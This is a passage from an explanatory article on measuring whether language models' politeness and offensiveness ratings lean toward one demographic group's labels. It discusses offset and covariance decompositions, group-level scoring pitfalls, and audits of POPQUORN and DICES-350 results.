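In the offset example, the model always gives the lower of the two ratings, which is one point below the midpoint. It matches A on three emails and B on the fourth, so its mean squared error is 1 for A and 3 for B. The average of d is 1 and m − f is always 1, so the offset part accounts for the whole gap of 2, and the covariance is zero. In the siding example, the model copies A every time. Neither group gives higher ratings on average, and the model's average offset from the midpoint is zero, so the whole gap of 4 comes from the covariance.

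A constant offset in a model's ratings can produce a racial gap in error on real data too. In Pei and Jurgens's regression, Black raters scored emails 0.13 points more polite than White raters did. If a model rated every email half a point below the midpoint between the groups, its squared error would be 0.13 larger for Black raters (2 × 0.13 × 0.5), even if it didn't follow White raters' judgement on any particular email. Several models underrate politeness, so this explanation needs ruling out. Adding half a point to every answer would remove this gap, but a constant adjustment wouldn't correct a model that copies one group's ratings.

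The two parts can also cancel. Suppose A rates four emails 1, 2, 3 and 4, B rates them 3, 4, 3 and 4, and the model rates them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The model is exactly one point away from both groups on every email, so any measure based on distance shows no gap. But the model ranks the emails in the same order as A, and its correlation is 1 with A and only 0.45 with B. The siding part adds 1 to B's relative error, and the offset part subtracts 1 because the model's high ratings bring it closer to the group that rates higher.

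The covariance needs some care, because it can be positive for a model that follows nobody. If A rates two emails 2 and 4, B rates them 1 and 5, and the model answers 3 to everything, its squared error is 1 for A and 4 for B. The model is closer to A only because A uses less of the scale. With more texts, a regression can separate this from real siding:

f = c + λm + κd

The constant c captures any overall offset, λ measures how strongly the model responds to the groups' shared rating, and κ measures the lean. A model that copies A has κ = −½, one that copies B has κ = ½, and one that always answers 3 has κ = 0.

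Sampling noise can also look like a lean toward one group's labels. If A's average comes from six raters and B's from one, the noise makes B's ratings more extreme, which raises the covariance even for a model that treats the groups alike. The same noise pushes κ toward A, so the model tends to look as if it ignores a group with few raters.

### Tests that keep the direction of the error

One way to look for a lean is to average the model's rating minus the group's rating, keeping the sign. In the offset example, this signed error is −0.5 for A and −1.5 for B, which correctly shows that the model rates too low. In the siding example, it is zero for both groups, so it misses the siding. The difference between the two signed errors can't reveal a lean either, because the model's rating cancels out and the difference always equals the average of d.

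A model's error doesn't cancel between groups if the model gives a separate answer for each one. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic, and compared the answers with the actual percentages for 120 comments, each labelled by about 55 women, 54 men and 15 non-binary people. When Gemma 3 12B predicted women's views, the size of its average signed error was 0.9 percentage points in the base version and 9.8 points in the instruction-tuned version. Yet the instruction-tuned version had the lower squared error because its answers varied far less. An unsigned score such as squared error would therefore improve even though the model's consistent error in one direction had grown.

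For yes-or-no labels, the equivalent is to count false alarms and misses against each group's own labels. Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017), in *Like trainer, like bot?*, did this with Wikipedia discussion comments, each labelled for toxicity by ten online workers. They trained some classifiers on men's labels and others on women's, then tested each kind against both groups' labels. The classifiers trained on men's labels caught 46 percent of the comments that men found toxic and 42 percent of those that women found toxic. The classifiers trained on women's labels showed a similar gap in the same direction, catching 47 percent and 43 percent respectively.

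The accuracy gap therefore didn't come from learning men's norms. It more likely arose because women's labels were harder to predict. The women agreed with each other slightly less than the men did (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.47 against 0.49), and fewer women than men rated each comment, so the women's averages were noisier. Binns and colleagues describe the result as more false positives on women's labels, but their figures indicate more false negatives, since the classifiers cleared harmless comments at similar rates for both groups.

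Counting false alarms and misses requires the label that each rater would have given, but many systems record only approval or disapproval. *Towards Inclusive Fairness Evaluation via Eliciting Disagreement Feedback from Non-Expert Stakeholders* (Telukunta and Nadendla, 2023) shows what can be calculated from such feedback. It is enough for an accuracy gap, because accuracy only counts agreements. But if a person disagrees with a score of 8 out of 10, the feedback doesn't show whether their own score would be higher or lower.

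Suppose a model rates 20 percent of comments "very offensive", and a group agrees with three quarters of those ratings. By Telukunta and Nadendla's bounds, the model caught between 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.80), or about 16 percent, and 100 percent of the comments that the group finds very offensive. That range is too wide to show whether the model misses a larger share of these comments for one group than for another.

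### Scoring only the texts that divide the groups

Including texts on which the groups agree can make a lean toward one group's labels look small. In the first example, the model that flags only A's 20 comments has an accuracy gap of 20 points over all 100 comments, but on the disputed comments it always matches A's labels and never B's. Scoring only the disputed comments makes the lean obvious, provided that the groups really disagree.

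To check for real disagreement, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, compare how well members of a group agree with each other and with everyone else:

group association index = agreement within the group / agreement with people outside it

An index of 1 means that group membership makes no difference to agreement. If agreement is 0.30 within the group and 0.20 with outsiders, the index is 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5, which suggests that the group shares a view outsiders don't hold. Either number alone could mislead, because low agreement with outsiders may just mean that nobody agrees about the task.

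A permutation test of the index randomly reassigns the raters' demographic profiles while keeping each person's ratings together. If few of the shuffled datasets give a value as extreme as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. Keeping each person's ratings together avoids the weakness of the POPQUORN regression, which treats one strict person's ratings as independent evidence.

The choice of groups also matters. Prabhakaran and colleagues cite earlier work in which safety ratings differed little by race or gender alone but did differ between combinations of the two. Men's and women's labels could therefore be too similar to test whether a model leans toward either group's, even if women of one race consistently disagreed with everyone else.

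Even if two groups differ overall, researchers still have to decide which texts to treat as disputed. Picking those with the largest gaps between the groups' observed averages is risky when one group has few raters. Suppose a comment would average 2 in both groups if everyone rated it, but while the six White raters average 2, the only Black rater happens to give it a 4. The comment looks disputed, and a model that answers 2 appears to side with White raters.

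A safer procedure is to split each group's raters in half, then use one half's labels to choose the disputed texts and the other half's labels to score the model. DICES-350 has enough Black and White raters for this, but POPQUORN does not.

### Comparing the model's shift with the real difference

If a model gives separate answers for two groups, researchers can also test how well it predicts where the groups differ. For each comment, Amin and colleagues subtracted the share of men who found it toxic from the share of women who did, and did the same with the model's two predictions. They then correlated the real and predicted differences across comments. A model can't do well on this test by predicting only how toxic people in general find each comment, because it would give the same answer for both groups and its predicted difference would always be zero.

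Both people and models were weak at predicting how groups' views differ. When men predicted men's views and women predicted women's, their predicted differences correlated with the real ones at 0.27. GPT-5.1 with moderate reasoning reached 0.34, which was not significantly better. For differences between men and non-binary people, the human correlation was 0.31, significantly higher than those of several models, including a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model at 0.07. A model can therefore have low squared error and still predict the differences between particular groups poorly.

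Neither humans nor models predicted the differences between women's and non-binary people's ratings. Amin and colleagues conclude that these two groups largely agree, in which case there would be nothing for a model to detect. But an average over 15 non-binary raters can easily be off by 10 percentage points, so small real differences could also have gone unnoticed.

### Comparing two sets of decisions

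The tests so far compare rater groups. Yu, Xi and Shetty (2026), in *Differential Parity*, ask instead whether two raters treat the people they judge differently, and they don't need a correct label to do so. If R₀ and R₁ are two raters' scores for the same people and G is the gender of the person judged, differential parity requires that

(R₀ − R₁) ⊥ G

The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of". Suppose one recruiter scores women a point higher than a second recruiter does, and men two points lower. The first then favours women by three points relative to the second. If the first had instead scored everyone a point higher, the difference between the recruiters' scores would be the same for women and men, so parity would hold and the overall offset wouldn't count as bias.

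Yu and colleagues compare the average difference for women with the average difference for men. They report a relative bias if a t-test gives a p-value of at most 0.05 and the effect size is at least 0.2. The effect size is the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the differences within each gender.

They tried this on 5,500 photographs of faces that the same 60 people had rated for beauty. One rater favoured women's faces over men's more than the average rater did, with an effect size of 0.47. In another test, on doctoral admissions, one committee member marked down applicants with American degrees relative to the committee's final decisions. The effect size was 0.52 in the first year and 0.45 in the next, which suggests a consistent tendency.

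The same calculation can compare a language model with each rater group. Suppose female raters give women's emails and men's emails the same average politeness score, 3.4. Male raters give women's emails 3.1 and men's 3.4, and the model gives them 2.8 and 3.1. The model is 0.3 points below male raters for both kinds of email, so it has parity with them. Compared with female raters, it is 0.6 points lower on women's emails and 0.3 lower on men's. The model therefore scores both kinds of email lower than either group does, and it also reproduces male raters' harsher scoring of women's emails.

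This doesn't show whether women's emails really are less polite or whether male raters are prejudiced. Differential parity is symmetrical, so it can't show which set of decisions is fairer, and Yu and colleagues warn that a company could make biased decisions look fair by comparing them with an equally biased reference. The t-test compares only averages, so a model could pass even if it scored half the women's emails two points lower than the raters did and the other half two points higher.

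### Is it unfair when neither group is wrong?

If one group's labels are wrong, a model that matches them is wrong too. But politeness or offensiveness may have no correct label, and people then disagree about whether it is unfair for a model to match one group's labels more closely.

One practical argument for a single shared standard is that a moderator has to leave a comment up or take it down, and a developer training a classifier usually needs one label per text. Omar and colleagues designed the AltRA-Test mainly for such uses, so it checks whether a model preserves the judgements that raters share. In their simulations of two groups with different views, a model that followed the larger group usually passed, but one that followed the smaller group rarely did if the larger group dominated the pool of raters.

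They found a similar problem in DICES-350. Four models passed when the test used all the raters together, but only Gemma 3 12B also passed in each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race. The other three failed among Latino raters. This is a warning sign of label skew rather than proof, because the test doesn't show which way the models erred or whose labels they followed instead. Agreement among the raters was also only 0.20, the lowest level at which Omar and colleagues recommend using the test.

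A shared standard can be a rule published by a platform rather than the majority's opinion. A model that applies the rule consistently may differ from every group's labels without favouring any group. But applying a rule and predicting a group's opinion are separate tasks, and a model given one may perform the other. When Amin and colleagues asked a Qwen 3 model what share of non-binary people would find a comment containing "MEN ARE TRASH" toxic, it answered 42 percent, reasoning that they weren't the target. The real figure was 89 percent. People also have to choose the rule, and Binns and colleagues argue that no classifier of offensive speech can be neutral.

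One argument for representing each group is that its members' labels may be better informed. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) points out that the people a comment targets often judge it differently from most raters, and may have experience or context that others lack. Outvoting them can then discard information. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) gives the example of older adults, whose views on ageing can differ from those of the mostly younger workers who label data online.

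This case is stronger when the same group keeps losing. Any single decision about a disputed comment will disappoint somebody, and a group that loses half of its disputes has little to complain about. With label skew, the same group loses most disputes, so its members keep seeing comments they find offensive stay up, or comments they find harmless disappear.

No single decision can satisfy two groups that want opposite things, and the members of each group disagree among themselves. Predicting a group's average opinion well is not enough either. Amin and colleagues found that one model estimated women's views about as accurately as the average of three to five women's labels, but they accept that some high-stakes decisions require the people affected to take part.

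Whether a lean toward one group's labels is a problem depends partly on what the ratings are for. If a developer presents a score as the way people in general would react, but the model consistently follows White raters, the score is misleading regardless of one's views on fairness. If a forum openly adopts one community's norms, following that community's labels is what its members asked for. Binns and colleagues accept that some communities may want this, while others want to keep people with different views in the conversation. They suggest that forums with the second aim ask why members of the underrepresented group leave. The forum should reduce misses if offensive comments drive them away, and false alarms if excessive removals do.

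## What a single overall score hides

Most evaluations report an aggregate score that pools raters, groups, items or tasks. This makes models easy to compare, but each average can hide an accuracy gap or a model's tendency to agree more with one group's labels.

### Pooling the raters

The simplest aggregate score counts every label equally. Leaving out the smallest groups, roughly 79 percent of POPQUORN's offensiveness labels come from White raters, 13 percent from Black raters and 8 percent from Asian raters. (These are estimates, based on White raters' share of the panel and the number of comments that Black and Asian raters covered.) Suppose a model agrees with 70 percent of each group's labels, and an update then lowers its agreement with Black raters to 60 percent. The pooled score becomes

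0.79 × 70 + 0.13 × 60 + 0.08 × 70 = 68.7

If agreement with Black raters falls by 10 points, the overall score falls by only 1.3 points. The developer might not notice, because the score's margin of error would be about 1.8 points on a test of 300 comments with eight labels each. If the update also raised agreement with White raters by 2 points, the overall score would go up.

Giving each group equal weight would increase the fall in the overall score from 1.3 points to 3.3. But the score still wouldn't show which group's result had dropped, and a 10-point gain for Asian raters would cancel the fall.

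Pooling also gives more weight to people who label more texts. Mokhberian and colleagues used the F1 score, which penalizes both false alarms and misses, to compare a classifier trained on majority labels with one trained to predict each rater's labels separately. The second classifier did better on pooled labels in all three datasets, but worse in all three when the researchers scored its predictions for each rater separately. On offensive tweets, it was 2.2 points ahead on the pooled score and 4.9 points behind on the per-rater score. It fell behind because people who had labelled only a few texts gave it too few examples to learn from. The other two reversals are less certain, since the per-rater differences (1.3 and 2.0 points) were small compared with the variation between training runs.

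### Taking a majority vote first

A majority vote removes disagreement before scoring even begins. Suppose all Black raters find a certain kind of joke offensive and everyone else finds it harmless. Suppose also that 13 percent of labels come from Black raters and that each joke has three labels chosen at random, the number that *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* drew from POPQUORN. The probability that at least two of the three come from Black raters is

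3 × 0.13² × 0.87 + 0.13³ = 0.046

The majority label is therefore "harmless" for about 95 percent of these jokes. A model that always answers "harmless" would be 95 percent accurate while contradicting every Black rater on every joke. Collecting more labels from the same mix of raters makes this worse. With nine labels per joke, Black raters would form a majority only 0.3 percent of the time.

If a dataset contains only majority labels, nobody can break the results down by rater group afterwards. Real disagreements are less clear-cut than this example, but a majority vote still discards any consistent difference in a small group's labels.

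### Averaging the ratings

Every rating affects an average, but the average doesn't show how much the raters disagreed. The four men and four women who rated the POPQUORN comment about religious politicians both gave it an average of 2.5, or 0.375 on the 0-to-1 scale that Occhipinti and colleagues use for mean ratings. But the men all answered 2 or 3, while the women answered 1, 1, 3 and 5. A model that predicted 2.5 would match both averages but be half a point away from every man's rating and, on average, 1.5 points away from the women's.

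The difference matters if a forum hides comments that users would rate 4 or higher. None of the men would want this comment hidden, but one of the four women would. Eight people are too few to show how men and women in general see the comment, but reporting the standard deviation next to the average (0.5 for the men and 1.7 for the women) would show that these two groups responded differently.

### Averaging over items and tasks

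Suppose men and women disagree about 100 comments, 50 on dating and 50 on politics. A model's judgements match the women's on every dating comment and the men's on every politics comment. Its average lean is zero, although its judgements consistently match one group's within each topic.

Occhipinti and colleagues found a real reversal of this kind when they asked 12 instruction-tuned models to rate politeness, offensiveness and the intimacy of tweets. Averaged over the three tasks, every model's ratings were closer to those of college-educated raters than to those of raters with only a high school education. On offensiveness, however, 9 of the 12 models were closest to raters with a high school education or less. Similarly, most models were closest to White raters overall, but half were closest to Asian raters on politeness. A developer who wants a model for one task should look at the results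 for that task rather than the average.

Averaging over tasks can also create a gap between groups that doesn't exist within any single task. Suppose a model predicts women's and men's labels equally well, with 90 percent accuracy on emails and 60 percent on Reddit comments. If 80 percent of the women's labels but only half of the men's are for emails, its overall accuracy is 84 percent for women and 75 percent for men, a 9-point gap due entirely to the different mix of tasks.

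Averaging over groups also hides differences between them. For example, demographic prompting can have almost no average effect because gains for some groups offset losses for others.

### A pooled pass that fails for one group

In a recent example, the pooled result of the AltRA-Test changes when researchers look at each group separately. Omar and colleagues drew 300 fresh samples of texts, with three human ratings per text, and replaced one of the three with the model's rating. A model passes if, in at least 95 percent of the samples, Krippendorff's alpha falls by less than a tenth of the human disagreement (1 minus the human raters' alpha). In DICES-350, where the human raters' alpha is 0.20, the fall must be less than 0.08.

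Eleven models were tested on DICES-350's chatbot conversations, each using the prompting method that worked best for it out of up to five. Of the four that passed with all raters pooled, only Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, also passed in each of the 13 rater groups (three by age, three by education, two by gender and five by race). Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among Latino raters, while GPT-5.6 Luna failed in three groups, including Latino raters. In every failure, the test statistic was only slightly below the pass mark of zero.

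These failures don't necessarily mean that the models predict Latino raters' views less accurately than other people's, because the pass mark depends on how much a group's members agree with each other. After the swap, one of the three pairs of ratings is still between two humans, and the other two pairs compare the model with a human. If h is the agreement among humans and m is the model's agreement with them, the panel's alpha is about (h + 2m)/3, assuming that the model uses each answer as often as the raters do. To pass, the model needs

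(h + 2m)/3 > h − 0.1(1 − h), or m > 1.15h − 0.15

The last column of this table gives the result for each racial group, ignoring sampling noise.

| Rater group | Raters in the test | Of whom DICES's creators excluded | Human agreement | Agreement the model needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 30 | 5 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Asian | 26 | 5 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Multiracial | 16 | 3 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Black | 29 | 6 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
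| Latino | 22 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

A model whose agreement with every group was 0.10 would pass for White, Asian and multiracial raters and fail for Black and Latino raters. For White raters, even a model that answered almost at random could come close to passing. The test compares the model with a typical member of each group, so the pass mark is higher for Latino raters, who agree with each other more. But the higher pass mark can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra both passed for Black raters, where the mark is nearly as high.

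The choice of raters may also have affected the results. The test included all 123 people recruited for DICES-350, even the 19 whom the dataset's creators excluded for careless work. The group sizes before and after that exclusion show that none of the 19 were Latino. Careless answers tend to lower agreement, which would have made the test easier to pass in every other racial group. Repeating the test without those 19 would show how much this mattered.

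Chance is another possible explanation. If a model had a 90 percent chance of passing in each group and the results were independent, it would pass in all 13 groups only 25 percent of the time. Omar and colleagues warn that passing every group gets harder as the number of groups grows. Three models failed in the same group, but all three faced the same 22 Latino raters, so one unusual panel could explain all three failures. The study clearly shows that a pooled pass doesn't guarantee a pass in every group, but it is only tentative evidence that these models serve Latino raters worse.

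### Breaking the score down by group

An alternative to a single score is a table with a score for each group and, where possible, each combination of groups. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, is the best-known case for doing this. It tested three commercial products that classified faces as female or male. IBM's product misclassified about 12 percent of faces overall, but 0.3 percent of lighter-skinned men and 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women. Separate scores for gender and skin type would have understated the problem, since the error rate was about 20 percent for all women and 22 percent for all darker-skinned people. Each face in this test had a single label that counted as correct, which is not true of text rated for politeness.

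*HumaniBench* (Raza, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) reports per-group accuracy for 15 newer models that answer questions about news photographs. It groups results by the gender, race, age, occupation and sport of the people shown, so the groups are made up of people being judged rather than raters. One task has about 1,800 multiple-choice questions. If these were spread evenly over ten combinations of race and gender, each would have 180 questions, and an accuracy of 80 percent would have a margin of error of 6 percentage points. With only 20 questions, the margin would be 18 points.

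Raters' scores can also differ by combination of race and gender. In the POPQUORN data that Occhipinti and colleagues analysed, Black men rated emails about 0.20 points more polite than the average rater did, while Black women rated them 0.06 points more polite. A single average for Black raters hides this difference. But each combination has few raters, so the difference could be due to chance.

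Evaluators often summarize a long table by its lowest score or by the largest gap between any two groups. Both make a model look more unequal than it is, because they select the groups whose scores chance has raised or lowered the most. Suppose a model's true agreement rate with the labels is 80 percent in every group, so there is no real gap, and a test set has 500 labels. The table below gives the average result for three ways of dividing those labels into groups.

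| Groups | Labels per group | Expected lowest score | Expected largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 250 | 78.6% | 2.9 points |
| Five racial groups | 100 | 75.3% | 9.3 points |
| Ten combinations of race and gender | 50 | 71.3% | 17.4 points |

With 50 labels, the standard error of a group's score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 5.7 points. The highest and lowest of ten such scores are on average 3.1 standard errors apart, which gives the gap of 17.4 points. An evaluator seeing these results might conclude that race matters more than gender and that combinations matter most, although the model treats everyone the same. If the groups differed in size, the smallest would be the most likely to have the lowest or highest score.

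An ordinary bootstrap confidence interval doesn't solve this. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people for whom a model was equally accurate, and computed an interval for the variance in accuracy between groups. In 1,000 simulations, the interval never included the true value of zero. With their noise correction, it included zero 99.7 percent of the time. The correction works for the variance but not for the lowest score or the largest gap. Researchers can use a permutation test for those.

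Reducing the largest gap between groups isn't always an improvement. If accuracy is 85 percent for White raters and 75 percent for Black raters, a developer could remove the gap by making the model 10 points less accurate for White raters. The lowest group score would still be 75 percent, so it wouldn't show a false improvement, but it leaves out every other group. Neither number can replace the full table of scores by group, which should include the number of raters and a margin of error for each.

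### When fairness metrics disagree

Even with plenty of data for each group, the result can depend on the metric. Occhipinti and colleagues compared models by s, which scores the similarity of whole distributions, and by mode accuracy, which looks only at the most common answer. Among base models, the gaps between groups mostly closed under mode accuracy, and a few reversed, so the same model could look closer to one group by s and to another by mode accuracy. Among instruction-tuned models, most racial gaps were larger under mode accuracy, and every model was closer to White raters by both metrics. The finding for instruction-tuned models is therefore more trustworthy than the one for base models.

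Alsayed (2026), in *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, makes a broader claim, that disagreement between metrics is high whatever the model or the threshold. The study used FaceNet, a face recognition model, to decide whether two photographs showed the same person. It divided people into four groups by the first letter of their names, which says nothing about race or gender, and reported these results:

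| Group | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

All three metrics put the groups in the same order, with A served best and D worst. Yet Alsayed reports values between 1.10 and 1.14 on a new Fairness Disagreement Index, where 0 means perfect agreement. For each pair of metrics, the index averages across groups the difference between the metrics' values, rescaled from 0 to 1, and the difference between the ranks they give the groups.

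The problem may be that high accuracy is good while high error rates are bad. If the index ranks groups by their raw values, group A comes first on accuracy and last on both error rates, which looks like strong disagreement. Ranking the results in the table this way gives an index of 0.91. Replacing accuracy with the overall error rate, so that a high value is bad on all three metrics, lowers it to 0.02.

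## What audits of politeness and offensiveness ratings found

In three audits, researchers had models rate emails and Reddit comments without mentioning anyone's gender or race, then compared the answers with human ratings. Most models' ratings were closer to White raters' than to Black raters', and hardly any were closer to one gender's than the other's. The racial gap is a fraction of a point on a five-point scale and partly results from how the researchers measured it.

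### Black, Asian and White raters' averages

Sun and colleagues tested nine models from 2022 to 2024 on POPQUORN's 1,500 comments and 3,718 emails, and compared each answer with the separate average ratings from White, Black and Asian raters. The table shows how much further the answers were from Black and Asian raters' averages than from White raters' averages, in points on the 1 to 5 scale. Differences marked "n.s." are not statistically significant.

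| Model | Politeness: Black | Politeness: Asian | Offensiveness: Black | Offensiveness: Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XXL | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| FLAN-UL2 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.05 (n.s.) |
| Tulu2-7B | 0.22 | 0.20 | −0.07 | 0.02 (n.s.) |
| Tulu2-13B | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
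| Mistral 7B | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.04 (n.s.) | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.04 (n.s.) | 0.11 |

On politeness, all nine models were closer to White raters. On offensiveness, six models were significantly closer to White raters than to Black raters, two showed no significant difference, and Tulu2-7B was closer to Black raters. Sun and colleagues write in their discussion that all nine models were closer to White raters on both tasks, but the offensiveness results support only the weaker claim in their abstract, which refers to "most models".

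The main weakness is sampling noise. On the emails that Black raters scored at all, there were only about 1.4 of them per email, compared with about five White raters. (These are estimates from each group's share of the labels.) Suppose a model's answers miss both groups' true averages by the same amount, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and that single ratings vary around those averages with a variance of 0.9. With n raters per email, the model's average error is then about

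0.80 × √(1 + 0.9/n)

This gives 0.87 for White raters and 1.03 for Black raters, a false gap of 0.16 points. The nine measured gaps average 0.19. Each email had about 1.2 Asian raters, which would produce a false gap of 0.19, and the measured gaps for Asian raters average 0.16. The same calculation for offensiveness gives false gaps of about 0.2 points, and only FLAN-T5-XXL, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 show larger gaps. Noise could therefore account for most of what Sun and colleagues found.

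They also tried three wordings of the prompt on four open models and saw little change in how well the answers correlated with the average rating across all raters. They didn't test whether the racial gaps held up under other wordings.

### The gap that remains with equal numbers of raters

Comparing a model's ratings with individual people's ratings avoids this problem, because it doesn't use group averages, which can include more people for some groups than for others. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet this way, using 4,500 offensiveness ratings and 11,151 politeness ratings from POPQUORN. It used a regression to predict how far the model's rating was from each person's, based on that person's race, gender, age, occupation and education. Unlike Pei and Jurgens's regression, this one adjusted for each rater as well as each text.

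The table shows the difference in distance for each pair of groups, with standard errors in brackets. A positive number means the model was further from the first group.

| Task and model | Black and White | Asian and White | Women and men | Non-binary people and men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness: GPT-4o | 0.22 (0.06) | 0.09 (0.08) | 0.00 (0.04) | −0.06 (0.12) |
| Offensiveness: Claude | 0.19 (0.06) | 0.03 (0.08) | −0.03 (0.04) | −0.01 (0.13) |
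| Politeness: GPT-4o | 0.14 (0.05) | −0.08 (0.07) | −0.05 (0.03) | −0.05 (0.10) |
| Politeness: Claude | 0.15 (0.05) | 0.00 (0.07) | −0.05 (0.03) | −0.05 (0.10) |

Only the differences between Black and White raters are statistically significant. The Asian–White gap that Sun and colleagues found is absent here, which is consistent with it being mostly noise. The Black–White gap is less likely to be noise, since it appears for both models and on both tasks.

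The gap between Black and White raters is small, though. All the recorded attributes together explain only 1.2 to 1.6 percent of the variation in distance. Two people who match on every attribute would still differ in their distance from the model by about 0.3 points on average, which is more than that gap. A moderator using GPT-4o could infer very little from a person's race about how well the model predicts that person's view. The gap matters more when a model labels thousands of texts, because individual differences average out but a consistent difference between groups remains.

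A weakness of the study is that the models' answer options didn't match the scale POPQUORN's raters used. The raters' scale ended with 5 for "very offensive", while the models chose from "not", "slightly", "moderately", "very" and "extremely" offensive, which were converted to 1 to 5. If a person and a model both considered a comment very offensive, the person's rating was 5 and the model's was 4. The politeness options had the same mismatch. This lowers the models' scores relative to people's, which increases their distance from anyone who gives high ratings, and Black raters gave higher ratings than White raters on both tasks. The researchers also ran each experiment only once.

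Occhipinti and colleagues gave 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download, the same wording that the raters saw. The models came from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Ministral 3, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 families and ranged in size from 4 to 70 billion parameters. Eleven were base models and 12 were instruction-tuned. The researchers compared each model's probabilities for the five options with the full distribution of each group's ratings. They did this for POPQUORN's emails and comments and for a separate set of tweets rated for intimacy.

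The base models' rating distributions were closer to White raters' than to Black raters', by an average of 0.089 on the similarity score s. For instruction-tuned models, the average gap was 0.047. Since s is 1 minus the Earth Mover's Distance divided by 4, these gaps equal 0.36 and 0.19 points on the rating scale.

The first of these figures is mostly an artefact. Base models spread their probability almost evenly over the five options, and a flat distribution is closer to the varied ratings of several people than to a single person's rating. Suppose a model puts 0.2 on each option and five White raters give a comment 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The Earth Mover's Distance between the model's distribution and theirs is 0.8. If only one of the five had rated the comment, the distance would have been 1.6 on average, even though the model's answer and the raters' opinions would be the same.

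When Occhipinti and colleagues kept one rating per group for each text, the base models' gaps mostly disappeared, but every instruction-tuned model stayed closer to White raters. With a single rating as the reference, the Earth Mover's Distance is the average distance between the model's possible answers and that rating, so this check closely resembles the comparison with individual raters. Both support a real Black–White gap for instruction-tuned models. However, the matched gaps were smaller than the original ones, so 0.19 points is an overestimate. Occhipinti and colleagues interpret only which group comes out closer, not by how much.

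### How low politeness ratings could produce the same pattern

A real accuracy gap between groups of raters could still arise because a model rates everything too high or too low. Occhipinti and colleagues found that their models rated the politeness of emails at about 2.5 on average on the 1 to 5 scale, while people rated it at 3.3. If a model rates everything too low, its ratings will be closest to those of whichever group gives the lowest ratings.

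In POPQUORN, Asian raters gave emails slightly lower politeness ratings than White raters did, while Black raters gave higher ones. Women also rated emails slightly lower than men did, and college graduates slightly lower than high school graduates. If the models simply rated too low, their ratings should be closer to those of Asian raters, women and college graduates, and further from those of Black raters.

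Occhipinti and colleagues tested 12 instruction-tuned models on politeness. Half of the models gave ratings closest to those of Asian raters. All 12 were closer to White raters than to Black raters, and all 12 were closest to college graduates. Where Sun and colleagues found a gender difference, the models' ratings were closer to women's.

When a model rates an email lower than both groups do, its errors for the two groups differ by as much as their ratings do, which averages 0.13 points for Black and White raters. An offset could therefore put a model up to 0.13 points further from Black raters than from White raters, nearly as much as the 0.14 and 0.15 points measured for GPT-4o and Claude. Those two models may not underrate politeness as much as the open models do, although the mismatched answer options would push their scores down.

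Researchers could test this explanation by raising all of a model's ratings until their average matches people's, then measuring the gaps again. None of the three audits reports such a test, or a comparison limited to texts on which the groups disagree. The audits therefore provide evidence of an accuracy gap on politeness but don't establish label skew.

For offensiveness, an offset toward higher ratings could instead hide a lean toward White raters. Occhipinti and colleagues' base models rated comments as more offensive than people did, which should bring them closer to Black raters, who gave the highest ratings. Among the instruction-tuned models, the gap on offensiveness was 0.023, or 0.09 scale points. That is less than half the gap measured for GPT-4o and Claude, perhaps because the mismatched options enlarged theirs. Three of the 12 instruction-tuned models were at least as close to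 Black raters as to White raters.

### Women and men

Sun and colleagues report that language models' politeness ratings are closer to women's than to men's, while *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* reports no gender effect. Their measurements differ less than their conclusions. GPT-4's ratings were 0.065 points closer to women's average ratings than to men's, and GPT-4o's and Claude's were each 0.05 points closer to women's individual ratings. Only the GPT-4 difference is statistically significant.

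Five of the nine models Sun and colleagues tested gave politeness ratings significantly closer to women's than to men's, by 0.02 to 0.07 points. Sampling noise probably didn't cause this, because women's average ratings vary slightly more from email to email than men's do, and extra noise would make a model look further from women. A tendency to rate emails lower overall than people do could explain much of the difference.

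On offensiveness, only FLAN-UL2 showed a significant difference, again in favour of women, and the difference would not remain significant after correcting for the testing of nine models. Occhipinti and colleagues found average gender gaps below 0.01 on their similarity score, which is less than 0.04 scale points.

These results are good evidence that the tested models are about equally accurate for women and men on these texts. They are weaker evidence about whether a model would side with men or women in a real disagreement, because men's and women's average ratings in POPQUORN hardly differ.

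There is too little evidence to draw any conclusion about non-binary people. The regression for GPT-4o and Claude used 124 of their offensiveness ratings and 333 of their politeness ratings, and its margins of error are around 0.2 points or more. The other two audits excluded non-binary people. The omission matters because non-binary raters' offensiveness ratings differed from men's far more than women's did.

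### Education and age

The largest difference in any of the three audits was by education. GPT-4o's and Claude's politeness ratings were 0.34 to 0.57 points further from those of people who hadn't finished high school than from those of people with more education. But only 76 of the 11,151 ratings came from people who hadn't finished high school, probably three or four people at about 22 sampled ratings each. Occhipinti and colleagues dropped the category because it was too small.

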